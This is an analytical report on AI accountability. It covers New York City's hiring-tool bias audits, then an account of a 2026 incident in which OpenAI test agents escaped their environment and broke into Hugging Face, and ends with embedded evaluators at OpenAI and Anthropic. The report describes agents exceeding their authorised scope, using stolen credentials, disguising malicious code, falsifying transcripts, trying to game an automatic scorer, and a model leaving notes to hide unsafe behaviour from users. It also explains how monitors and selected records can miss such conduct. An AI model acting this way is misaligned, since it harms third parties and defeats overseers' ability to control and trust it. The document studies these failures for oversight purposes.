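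Suppose two employers buy the same résumé scorer. The law applies to the first, which gives the score 40% of the weight and an interview and a skills test 30% each. It doesn't apply to the second, which weights all three equally. Applicants can't see the weights, and the official weights may not match how a busy hiring manager decides.

An employer that uses a covered tool has three duties under New York City Council's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) and the agency's rule:

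1. An independent auditor must have tested the tool for bias within the past year. The auditor can't have helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, and can't work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either.
2. The employer must publish a summary of the results on its website before it uses the tool.
3. The employer must tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days in advance, that it will use the tool and which qualifications the tool assesses. Applicants can ask for another selection process, but the employer doesn't have to offer one.

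Employers still hire their own auditors, as Gujarat's plants did before the reform there. The fine is up to $500 for a first violation and $500 to $1,500 for each later one, and each day of noncompliant use is a separate violation. Wright and colleagues put the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, which a large employer could easily pay.

### The impact ratio

The audit must report an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

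impact ratio = the group's selection rate ÷ the selection rate of the most selected group.

In an invented example, a hiring tool passes 300 of 1,000 men and 100 of 500 women on to an interview. The selection rates are 30% and 20%, so the women's impact ratio is 0.20 ÷ 0.30 ≈ 0.67. Under a long-standing rule of thumb called the four-fifths rule, US regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a sign of possible discrimination, so this tool would fall short.

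Local Law 144 has no pass mark, however. The employer can publish the 0.67 and keep using the tool. The agency's guidance confirms that employers need not act on the result, according to National Law Review's *The Impact of New York Anti-Discrimination Amendments on AI Use*. Other anti-discrimination laws still apply, so a rejected applicant might use the published figure in a lawsuit.

If the tool scores applicants instead of selecting them, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median. This can miss large disparities among the top scorers. Suppose half the men and half the women score above the median, but nearly everyone in the top 5% is a man. The audit ratio is 1.00, yet an employer that interviews only the top 5% sees almost no women. In *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues criticise the required figures for not matching how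 employers use the tools.

### How many employers published an audit

About five months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for audits and notices from 391 employers. According to Consumer Reports' *New Research*, the researchers drew a random sample from a list that included firms that had recently hired Cornell graduates and firms known for their internships. Students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer, and the researchers then asked the employers to correct any mistakes.

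They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices among the 391 employers. Of the 267 employers with open jobs under the city's jurisdiction, they found audits for 14 (5%) and notices for 12 (4%).

It would be a mistake to conclude that the other 95% broke the law. Wright and colleagues list seven possible reasons for a missing audit or notice. The employer may:

- not use such a tool;
- not know about the law;
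- have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool;
- still be looking for an auditor;
- have done the audit and kept the results back to avoid legal trouble;
- have sent its notices by email or post;
- have put the documents where nobody could find them.

Outsiders can't tell which of these cases are breaches. The researchers, who call this "null compliance", could count the employers that showed they were complying but not those breaking the law.

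Gerchick and colleagues later found audits for only about 2% of the Fortune 500, although more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, according to an industry report. The law doesn't cover much of what such software does, so comparing the two figures overstates the problem. Still, 2% seems low for a kind of tool that appears widespread in surveys.

The law also gives employers a reason not to publish their audit results. Anyone suing an employer for discrimination could use a bad published ratio as evidence, and such a suit could cost the employer far more than the city's fines. Employers that publish nothing pay a fine only if the city finds out that they use a covered tool. In the inequality S > q × d × P, the saving S now includes the avoided lawsuit, so S is largest for the employers with the most biased tools.

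The published audits therefore probably show better results than hiring tools get overall. In the reports that Wright and colleagues collected, 96% of the impact ratios were above 0.8. Consumer Reports mentions other research suggesting that many hiring tools would fall short of that threshold.

### The Comptroller's audit of the city's enforcement

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public agencies, published a review of the city's enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had relied mainly on complaints, and Cunningham and Witt report in *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) that it received very few. The number of complaints is a poor measure of how many employers complied, because applicants rarely know that a tool has scored them or how much the score counted.

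The Comptroller's auditors also called 311, the city's hotline, with test complaints, and 75% of the calls never reached the agency, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to take the complaint to the employer.

The agency had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's auditors reviewed the same 32 and found at least 17 potential problems with the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and the way companies posted the results. If all 17 were real, the agency's chance of detecting a breach in the material it reviewed (d) was at most 1 in 17, or about 6%. Some may not be breaches, and one company may account for several. But differences of opinion can hardly explain the whole gap, especially since the agency had not followed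 its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office.

The choice of companies was a bigger weakness. According to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, the 32 companies came from lists of those that had already published audits. The review therefore never examined employers that had published nothing, however biased their software. Wright and colleagues thought that the law gave the agency no power to investigate without a complaint, but the Comptroller's office concluded that the agency had this power and rarely used it.

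The agency replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to route complaints properly, consult the city's technologists, check that employers renew their audits each year, and ask for demonstrations of the tools. But it declined to study why so few people complain, to develop ways of finding breaches without a complaint, or to investigate all the potential violations the Comptroller's auditors had found.

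These refusals leave the main weakness in place. Better reviews of published audits will catch careless employers that tried to comply, but not employers that never published an audit. The agency also found little non-compliance, but it had hardly looked, so this is weak evidence that non-compliance is rare. Timko and Schmidt still expect tighter enforcement, though they write for DCI, a consulting firm that sells bias audits and would benefit from it.

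### What changed in 2026

Sam Levine, who used to run consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission, has since become the agency's commissioner. According to WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the mayor plans to add 71 positions to a staff of 450, and in September Levine announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. The agency also warned companies that autumn about algorithms that harm workers. Its $131.5 million settlement with DoorDash over delivery workers' pay, also reached in September, shows that it can take on large companies when it has evidence. It would still need a way to find employers that use covered hiring tools without disclosing them.

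New York City Council's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) orders a study of how automated hiring tools affect employees. In December 2025 New York State amended its human rights law to say expressly that a practice can be discriminatory because of its effects, even if nobody intended them. The amendment could push employers to fix or drop biased tools, but it also makes a bad published audit more dangerous to them.

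Cunningham and Witt report that Illinois now bars employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, a standard New York City's law lacks. Connecticut's new law, which takes effect in October 2027, borrows from New York City's but requires notices instead of bias audits. Connecticut courts may consider an employer's anti-bias testing when they judge a discrimination claim, which gives employers some reason to test their tools voluntarily.

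### Did the audits change any tools?

There is hardly any evidence that the audits made developers safer, and the published reports are too poor to settle the question. Gerchick and colleagues collected every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, a total of 116 audits in 44 reports. In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. This is compatible with the earlier study, in which 96% of ratios were above 0.8, because its reports contained about 30 ratios each, and 4% of 30 is roughly one low ratio per report.

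Employers did publish some awkward figures, and the next year's audits might have shown whether anyone had acted on them. But the researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023. The reports also lacked version numbers or other signs of whether the tool had changed, so a better ratio in 2024 could mean that the vendor had fixed the tool or that different people had applied. Some of the later reports seemed to use data from the same period as the earlier ones. Employers and auditors often posted the new report at the old web address, which erased the earlier figures needed for comparison.

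Many of the audits were also a poor basis for changing anything. In 16% of the reports, the auditors used test data instead of records of real applicants, and some of these auditors generated scores with a random-number function. Random scores are the same on average for every group, regardless of how the real tool scores them. Auditors could also pool data from several employers, so readers often couldn't tell how much of it came from the employer that posted the report. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, point out that the city's rules largely let the auditor decide how to get access to the tool, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

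Missing data made the ratios even less certain. In the earlier example, suppose another 200 applicants didn't give their sex. If all 200 were women and the tool rejected them, the women's selection rate would be 100 ÷ 700, or 14%, and their ratio would fall from 0.67 to 0.48. If all 200 were women and the tool selected them, the women's selection rate would be 300 ÷ 700, or 43%. Women would then have the highest selection rate and a ratio of 1.00, and the men's ratio would be 0.30 ÷ 0.43 ≈ 0.70. Both extremes are unlikely, but 83% of the audits had gaps of this kind. Gerchick and colleagues calculate that 70% of the impact ratios could fall below 0.8 in the worst case. The share drops to 28% if they assume that the unknown applicants had the same mix of groups as the rest.

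Even when a sound audit gives a bad result, the employer can seldom fix the tool, because most employers lease their tools from vendors. Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually see how the tool works inside or what data the vendor trained it on. The employer can press the vendor to change the tool, give its score less weight or stop using it. Columbia News Service's *City’s Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) reports that some employers avoided the tools even without enforcement. This is the clearest sign that the law changed behaviour, but it doesn't show that hiring became fairer, because the law doesn't require bias audits of the people who read the applications instead. Vendors may also have improved their tools before an audit, but the published reports wouldn't show this.

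### The gap in coverage

New York's audit requirement produced few visible audits, but employers decided for themselves whether it applied to them, and the city mostly waited for complaints. Its experience is therefore not good evidence against audits in general. Nobody can list the New York employers that must have an audit, whereas in Gujarat the researchers could list 473 plants that had to be audited, so a missing report there would have been noticeable.

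According to Consumer Reports, the 2024 study's researchers suggest defining coverage by what a tool does. A tool that ranks applicants could then be covered regardless of how much weight the employer gives its ranking. Both they and Gerchick and colleagues also want a central public collection of the audits. A cheaper remedy would be to require every employer that uses such software but considers itself exempt to file a short statement explaining why. The city could check a random sample of the statements, and there would be a written record of any false claim.

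Lawmakers who require audits of frontier developers have an easier task because there are only a few such companies and they are well known. But a developer might still get to decide which of its models the requirement covers.

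## The outside investigation of OpenAI's Hugging Face incident

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI invited in three outsiders after a serious accident. They saw much more than the researchers in New York, who could see only what employers chose to publish.

In July OpenAI was testing how well its models could attack software. It ran the tests with AI agents, which are copies of a model that carry out tasks on their own with software tools, and with some of the safeguards used in its public products switched off. The agents got out of the test environment, and between 11 and 13 July they broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI (2026) disclosed the incident on 21 July, a day after finding the first evidence that its own agents had taken part.

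Eight days later, OpenAI agreed to an outside investigation. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, sent Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of misbehaving AI, joined them. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) came out on 26 August, the same day as OpenAI's own technical report.

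### The terms of the visit

The visit resembled an inspection in that outsiders entered the building, read internal records and questioned staff. But the three outsiders needed an invitation, whereas inspectors normally have a right to enter.

OpenAI chose the dates the investigators could study, 26 June to 13 July. The two sides agreed on seven questions, such as which models took part, how the agents worked together and whether they hid what they were doing. The agreement excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards, its own investigation and its planned fixes. OpenAI could also redact anything that wasn't already public. It let the investigators print thirty of the over 100 verbatim extracts they had collected from the agents' written reasoning. The investigators state that, apart from the gaps they mark, OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions.

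METR took no payment, but OpenAI gave it free use of its models, worth about $400,000, to analyse the records. METR therefore depended less on OpenAI's money than Gujarat's auditors did on money from the plants they audited. But METR needs good relations with AI companies, and the investigators knew that their report might discourage other developers from allowing outside investigations. They acknowledge that these concerns affected some decisions about wording and redactions, but they stand by their conclusions.

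A commenter on LessWrong's copy of the report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior*, called OpenAI's terms extremely restrictive. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the NTSB, the US agency that investigates air crashes, even if that required a law.

### How the investigators found gaps in their records

The original plan was a single two-day visit, from 29 to 31 July. OpenAI first supplied about 80 transcripts and later about 200 more, each recording one agent's actions and reasoning. It also supplied 1.2 million entries from an improvised message board where the agents had left each other notes and files. The investigators didn't know how much was missing.

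On a second visit, on 5 and 6 August, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages from the board and looked for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could trace only three to a transcript they had. OpenAI repeated the test with about 300 such messages and concluded that the transcripts covered only about 30% of the relevant activity.

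There is no sign that OpenAI was hiding the rest. Its staff had searched for signs of the break-in, which is a sensible way to reconstruct an attack but is unlikely to produce a complete record. For the third visit, on 15 and 16 August, OpenAI supplied all 1,196 transcripts in the main test runs that mentioned the message board. The investigators then repeated their test on 100 messages. They found the exact action behind 93 and the probable agent behind another six, but could not trace the last one.

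METR concludes that its final set of about 1,300 transcripts included the agents behind well over 95% of the board's activity. This claim is slightly stronger than the sample alone supports, because even if 4% of the messages had come from missing agents, a sample of 100 would contain one or none of those messages about 9% of the time. But the final set is clearly an improvement on the first.

The test is a good model for other inspectors because it used one set of records to find gaps in another. But it depends on the first set being reliable. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained enough access to alter it. METR thought tampering was unlikely but couldn't rule it out.

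The extra visits also changed the findings. The investigators did not learn until the third visit that some agents had falsified parts of their own transcripts.

The outside investigators spoke with nine OpenAI researchers in some depth. They could not run the research model that had done most of the damage, which OpenAI had also barred its own researchers from using. They also could not search OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask for each new set of data.

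### AI agents as an investigator's tool

Most of the transcripts were many millions of tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that models process). Even at two million tokens each, one person would need roughly 65 working years to read them all. The investigators therefore gave most of the reading to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, one of OpenAI's public models. These agents searched the transcripts, summarized them and picked out passages for people to read. They produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, much of which the team had to accept without checking.

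METR judged that this analysis was often unreliable. One agent left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another reported differences between two sets of transcripts that didn't exist. The summaries were also sometimes too charitable to the agents under investigation. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to Hugging Face's code under a harmless-sounding description. The first summary did not make clear that this was deceptive. The team had a second agent review the case, and it reported that the first might have overstated the problem, because the other agents on the message board had approved the change.

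Copies of GPT-5.6 Sol helped with the investigation, even though it was one of the two models in the attack. METR noticed no lies in the copies' analysis but wasn't confident that it would have caught any.

The agents did better when someone could check their answers. The transcripts lacked times for individual actions, so the agents built a program to estimate them. When the investigators asked OpenAI for the true times of 20 actions, the estimates were accurate to within a few minutes. Counts of behaviour are less reliable. The figure of about 700 attackers comes from an AI scan of the transcripts, and a similar scan for falsified records missed several cases that the team found in other ways.

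METR thinks a competent person with enough time would have avoided most of the errors, but nobody could have done the job in six days without AI. Future investigators could check a random sample of the summaries by hand, much as Gujarat's engineers re-checked the auditors' readings. They could also use a rival company's model, if the developer agreed to let it process confidential records.

### The two reports compared

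OpenAI drew on the outside investigators' work for its own report, but they didn't see that report before publication and hadn't agreed to confirm it.

| Point | OpenAI's account | METR and Redwood's account | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models | An internal research model did most of it; GPT-5.6 Sol took part | About 95% of the agents ran the research model and 5% GPT-5.6 Sol | Confirmed, with figures added |
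| Scale | No total for agents or messages | About 1,200 agents and over 70,000 messages and files; about 700 agents joined the attack | Added |
| Apparent aim | To find solutions to the test tasks | Mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked | Partly disputed |
| False records | No observed tampering with agents' actions reached the logs that graders or monitors see | About 7% of transcripts contained some falsified output | In apparent conflict |
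| Hiding from people | Little evidence | Rare and weak evidence, though scans could have missed some | Consistent but not settled |
| Warning signs since May | Several, some of which staff noticed | Mostly out of scope | Unchecked |
| New monitoring | Would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in | Out of scope | Unchecked |

Accounts of the agents' aim differ less than they seem to. In late July, Fortune (2026) reported that the agents had been looking for answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI's report gives much the same explanation. But *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that the agents had a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours. Their written reasoning shows that they expected the scorer to check how they had obtained each answer, so they wanted to find out how the scorer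 worked. OpenAI's version of the test made no such check.

The investigators had an AI agent classify the reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack in its busiest hour. It found that 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' records. The scorer was the main aim for about 60%, and solutions or records for about 30%. The investigators had no time to check these labels carefully. METR's explanation is probably the better one. If it is right, hiding the answers more securely won't stop the agents, because they are trying to fool the scorer.

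OpenAI's report better explains why so many agents cheated. The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board were among those 198. Many of these unsolved tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI also found that the longer it let agents work, the more likely they were to use the board.

The conflict over false records is harder to resolve. METR found at least 96 transcripts in which an agent had made one command appear to run while something else happened, though all the cases it found were small and obvious experiments. Both accounts could be true if OpenAI's graders and monitors read different logs from the ones METR received, but neither report shows whether they did. This matters to future inspectors because transcripts are the main evidence of what an agent did.

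The outside investigators also scanned all the transcripts for agents that had tried to warn a person. They found none, though three to six had considered it.

### What the outsiders could not examine

OpenAI itself supplied the facts that were most embarrassing to it. In May, agents in training began leaving each other notes, and around 26 May an internal team saw some of the notes and some forbidden internet access. On 27 June, a security alert led staff to a test whose agents were using an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop it. A week later, heavy traffic from agents knocked out an internal service. OpenAI repaired the service, closed some of the gaps and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July, four days before the break-in.

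Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signs that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI deserves credit for publishing them. But no outsider has checked whether the list is complete, or investigated why the people who saw the signs didn't do more. METR saw one transcript from before 6 July, and relied on OpenAI's assurance that METR was missing no critical steps from the days after 6 July.

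The end date excluded another serious episode, on 19 July, when agents running a different internal model gained control of parts of OpenAI's own research systems. That model belonged to the same family as Astra, which OpenAI released in September, though the two models' later training differed. Investigating this episode might have revealed more about Astra, which people now use, than investigating the Hugging Face break-in could.

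METR had proposed a broader investigation. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*, investigators would examine which training runs had reinforced the bad behaviour and whether the developer's planned fixes would work, which could take weeks or months. OpenAI looked into the first question and reported that agents increasingly probed their surroundings during one training run. No outsider has checked this finding either. METR also notes that other companies' agents have improvised message boards, but it had no mandate to investigate whether July's events were part of a wider pattern.

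### What changed because of the incident, and what because of the report

OpenAI made its most drastic changes before the outside investigators arrived on 29 July, so the incident, rather than the investigation, caused them. It began stopping the tests on 19 July and had blocked them completely by the next day. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the research model and the models derived from it.

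OpenAI's longer-term plan came out alongside the two reports on 26 August. The company had automatically monitored models' written reasoning mostly in internal coding work, and it extended this monitoring to the training and testing of its frontier models. The most severe alerts now page staff at any hour. If staff can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also drawing up rules on which behaviour staff must escalate and who can halt a test.

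The investigators may have influenced this plan, because OpenAI received their drafts throughout August. But the plan's main measures address failures that OpenAI could see in its own records, such as the decision of 27 June, and the investigators had no mandate to assess them. OpenAI would probably have adopted most of the plan anyway.

The outside investigators' clearest effect was to improve the evidence. They showed that OpenAI's selection of transcripts left out most of the attack, and OpenAI then assembled a much fuller selection. They also told the public how large the attack was. OpenAI had disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), but its report three weeks later still did not say how many agents had used the board.

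It is unclear how well the new measures work. OpenAI halted the rollout of GPT-6.1 Astra in September, reportedly because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope, which was also the problem in July. The new training may have failed to remove the behaviour, or OpenAI may have become better at noticing it before release.

### Would a routine inspection have prevented the break-in?

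An investigation after an accident can establish facts that a published framework doesn't contain. OpenAI's framework required safeguards during development only for models at its Critical threshold, and OpenAI didn't classify any model as Critical until September. An outsider who compared OpenAI's conduct with the framework in June might well have found no breach. The records from July and the preceding weeks showed how agents behaved with some safeguards off, which alarms went off and what the on-call staff decided.

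This case is weak evidence that an inspector would have caught the problem in June. The investigators knew which test and which dates to look at, and they found most of their transcripts by searching for the message board's location. A routine inspector would have known none of this and would have had to pick one test out of everything the company was running.

The agents also moved quickly, breaking into Hugging Face on 11 July, three days after they set up their new message board. A yearly or even monthly visit would very likely have missed those three days. Even with plenty of help, the investigators needed 18 days from their first arrival to finish working with a nearly complete set of transcripts.

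The earlier warning signs lasted for weeks, so an inspector who had asked for recent security alerts at the end of June could have found one. But OpenAI's staff had already found it and let the test continue. The inspector would have had to take the same evidence more seriously, and either have the power to stop the test or persuade someone who had it. An outsider who didn't need the test results might have been more cautious, but one accident can't show how often that would happen.

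OpenAI was also unusually cooperative. While dealing with a public scandal, it gave the investigators over a thousand unredacted transcripts and invited them back twice. A company that has had no accident has less reason to give this much access, unless a law or contract requires it.

The threat of a penalty would probably have done little, because nothing in either report suggests that anyone at OpenAI deliberately broke a promise. A routine inspector might have been more useful for testing the alarm system. An inspector who set off a harmless alert and timed how long it took to reach someone who would stop the agents could have found the weakness of 27 June without knowing about the message board.

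## Embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic

Outsiders spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face break-in. In September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies for much longer, without waiting for something to go wrong.

### Testing nearly finished models

Until then, outsiders had mostly tested models shortly before release. OpenAI has given outside testers early versions of its models since GPT-4 in 2023. In the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), it reported that its testers, including METR and the research group Apollo Research, had received early checkpoints (copies saved partway through training) and final launch candidates of its o3 model.

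Such tests can show how well a model hacks, for example, but they are a poor guide to how it will behave elsewhere. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research says in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make sure the results hold outside the test settings.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), published in May, had a wider scope, covering the AI agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models and their raw written reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the companies also shared unpublished information, such as how they used the models. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge.

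OpenAI had this warning roughly two months before its agents broke into Hugging Face. But the warning was a general conclusion about four companies' agents, so it probably didn't identify any particular test that OpenAI should stop.

### Apollo's case for studying the training

In a post listed among its *All Science Papers*, Apollo Research argues that tests of a finished model will not be enough to detect scheming, in which a model secretly works against its developers' aims. It wants outsiders to assess the training run as well. They would look at checkpoints from different stages, the tasks and rewards that shaped the model, records of its attempts, and how the developer responded to warning signs.

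One reason is that a model may behave differently when it knows it is being tested. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* mentions earlier research in which Apollo and OpenAI found this. Training can also hide a fault. For example, an early checkpoint might lie about its work in 5% of tasks. If the developer penalises every lie that its monitor catches, the measured rate might fall to 0.1% by release. An evaluator who tests only the finished model can't tell whether it stopped lying or learned to lie in ways the monitor misses. With the training records, the evaluator could look for early lies that the monitor missed and check whether lies of that kind became more common.

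OpenAI has reported that, during training, GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions for later versions of itself to hide errors and unsafe behaviour from users. A final test could easily have missed this.

Tests before release also come too late for models a company already uses internally, such as the one that did most of the damage at Hugging Face.

Apollo isn't a neutral judge of this idea, since it planned to carry out such assessments itself. These assessments also depend on records that the developer supplies, and METR found in August that a developer's first selection can be incomplete. But the basic argument is sound, because a test of the finished model can't show what happened during its development.

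### The pledges and the Forum's conditions

On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed that every frontier developer give embedded evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", according to Engadget's *Anthropic picks Accenture for third-party AI safety evaluations*. The evaluators would check that the company follows its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and assess whether its models behave as intended. Sam Altman pledged the same for OpenAI that day, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

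Six days later the AI Evaluator Forum, which publishes standards for outside evaluations, released an open letter signed by more than 100 people, including the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton. AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

1. Evaluators are independent and keep full editorial control. The AI company doesn't own or govern them, has no other significant business with them, and doesn't make their pay depend on what they find.
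2. Each company takes in several organisations with different expertise and lets them publicise their disagreements.
3. Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, and can speak directly to the company's board. The company may redact only for a limited time, and only to protect critical interests such as security, privacy and intellectual property.
4. The company can't punish evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
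5. Evaluators get the same access as the company's own highly privileged employees, apart from data belonging to customers and other third parties. They can also talk to relevant staff one to one.

The fifth condition is more demanding than the companies' pledges. A junior employee of a large company may see very little of its most sensitive work, so a company could give evaluators "employee-like" access without showing them much.

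The right to publish soon became the main point of dispute. Amodei had said that evaluators should publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks who said that, as of 5 October, both companies were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions. OpenAI said that it redacts confidential information but doesn't seek to approve the full text of reports.

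The companies fear that evaluators could take trade secrets to rivals. Two ideas under discussion were to have company employees observe the evaluators and to bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. Observation could make the evaluations worse because staff are likely to be less frank in front of a colleague. The ban could also make them worse, because an evaluator who knows several companies can tell which practices are unusually lax. Few organisations do this work, so the ban could also leave some developers without a good evaluator.

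### OpenAI's four agreements

On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations it calls embedded assessors. Apollo and METR were already well known for testing OpenAI's models. Transluce is a non-profit research lab that studies how models behave. Goodfire specialises in interpretability, the study of the calculations inside a model.

The table draws on Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, the OpenAI and Apollo announcements that Mowshowitz quotes, and press reports, including ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* and Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding good results, and reward hacking means earning the reward by cheating.

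| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question | Could models covertly work against OpenAI's intentions, and would its safeguards detect it? | What misbehaviour occurred in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, and what did its tests and monitors miss? | How well do OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What can a model's internals reveal about faults during training? |
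| Duration | Four months | Not reported | Six weeks from early December | Not reported |
| Team | Six people | Not reported | Transluce staff whom OpenAI approves | Interpretability researchers |
| Models | Selected public and unreleased models and checkpoints | Relevant checkpoints from the run | A handful, at least one of them internal-only | Internal models |
| Data | Relevant code, training data, test results and flagged behaviour | Training, test and monitoring records from the run | Selected tests, many past transcripts, safety documents | Model internals |
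| Staff | Employees whom OpenAI selects; Apollo can suggest others | Not reported | Researchers whom OpenAI approves | OpenAI's researchers are the main users of the findings |
| Publication | Two reports, with limits on findings from staff conversations | Findings, after redaction | One report, with nothing on internal-only models | Findings as the work goes on, after redaction |
| Redaction | Confidential information, including evidence, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable | Confidential information | Intellectual property and other non-public information | Confidential information |
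| Payment | Not reported | None, under METR's usual policy | None; OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Not reported |

Apollo's assessment is the most ambitious of the four. It will examine four claims: that training didn't reward subversion, that strong tests don't provoke it, that models haven't attempted it during internal use, and that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind it. Apollo could check the second claim with little more than access to the model, but it needs OpenAI's records to check the first and third because they concern past events.

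The third claim will be especially hard to establish because Apollo can't conclude that no model attempted subversion unless it knows its records are nearly complete. Apollo also has access only to agreed models and periods, so an attempt outside them would not count against the claim.

METR can set its own priorities within its assigned run and decide what to search for. The run is OpenAI's largest so far, and choosing by size leaves little room to pick an unusually well-behaved one. But according to Mother Jones, OpenAI acknowledges in a footnote that the scope is narrower than METR proposed in October. METR had wanted access to code and infrastructure comparable to that of an employee studying the same questions.

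Mowshowitz welcomes Goodfire's extra help but thinks it looks like contract work for OpenAI. He also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for over $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. An organisation that mainly helps a developer fix its models can make them safer, but readers have less reason to treat its findings as an independent check.

The four main questions don't cover whether OpenAI follows its own safety framework. The assessors will mostly evaluate models, monitors and tests, which could reveal serious dangers that the framework doesn't mention. But they could all finish their work without establishing whether OpenAI ran every test it had promised. OpenAI says the assessments support its commitments under the White House accord.

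### Attestation and redaction

Apollo can publish information from its conversations with OpenAI's staff only if it can prove the information independently or OpenAI confirms it in a formal statement, called an attestation. For example, if an engineer told Apollo that staff had switched off a monitor for a week, Apollo could look for a gap in the monitor's logs and publish what it found. If it couldn't see the logs, it would have to ask OpenAI for an attestation. If OpenAI refuses to provide one, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

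This rule has some merit. Engineers misremember things and repeat rumours about other teams. The company would also find it harder to disown a formal statement than an employee's casual remark.

But the rule works worst for facts that leave no record. A log may show that a team shortened a test, but only the people present may know that a manager ordered the change to protect a launch date. OpenAI has the least reason to attest to such facts.

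Redaction raises a similar problem. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence behind a conclusion, and readers would then have to take the conclusion on trust. But Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions, and Transluce will publish what access it requested and whether OpenAI granted it. These disclosures discourage OpenAI from refusing, because readers will know about a refusal even if they don't know what was withheld.

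Transluce can't publish any results about internal-only models, so the public wouldn't learn from its report if one misbehaved as OpenAI's research model did in July. Transluce will give its full findings to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, and it can take disputes over access or redactions there. Outsiders couldn't press OpenAI about a problem they didn't know existed, so the committee would have to act on the findings.

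### Anthropic and Accenture

Anthropic chose a very different first partner, announcing on 18 September that Faculty, an AI business owned by the consulting firm Accenture, would lead its embedded evaluation. In *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the company says evaluators will be able to watch models in training, follow decisions about building and releasing them, and speak directly to employees. They could also verify that the company is keeping its safety commitments, which is closer to a compliance review than anything in OpenAI's four agreements.

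| | Accenture's Faculty | METR and other organisations |
|---|---|---|
| Status | Partnership announced on 18 September | In talks about pilots in September |
| Task | Evaluating and attacking models, assessing their alignment, testing safeguards | Parts of embedded evaluation |
| Duration | Accenture and Anthropic plan to invest over five years | Not reported |
| Access | Comparable to an employee's, with details still open | Not reported |
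| Publication | Anthropic reserves the right to approve new evaluators' reports | Evaluators that have worked with Anthropic before decide what to publish |
| Payment | Anthropic pays directly | The organisations use their own money |

Anthropic told Reuters in October that it would comment on and approve reports by new firms while they learned how its models work and built a relationship with the company. Reuters doesn't report whether Anthropic counts Faculty as new. If Anthropic does, Faculty, the evaluator it pays, will also have the least control over its own reports.

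Accenture was already a business partner. The two companies have run a joint business group under a partnership announced in December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. This appears to break the Forum's first condition, which rules out other significant commercial business. A harsh report could damage a relationship that earns Accenture money from other work.

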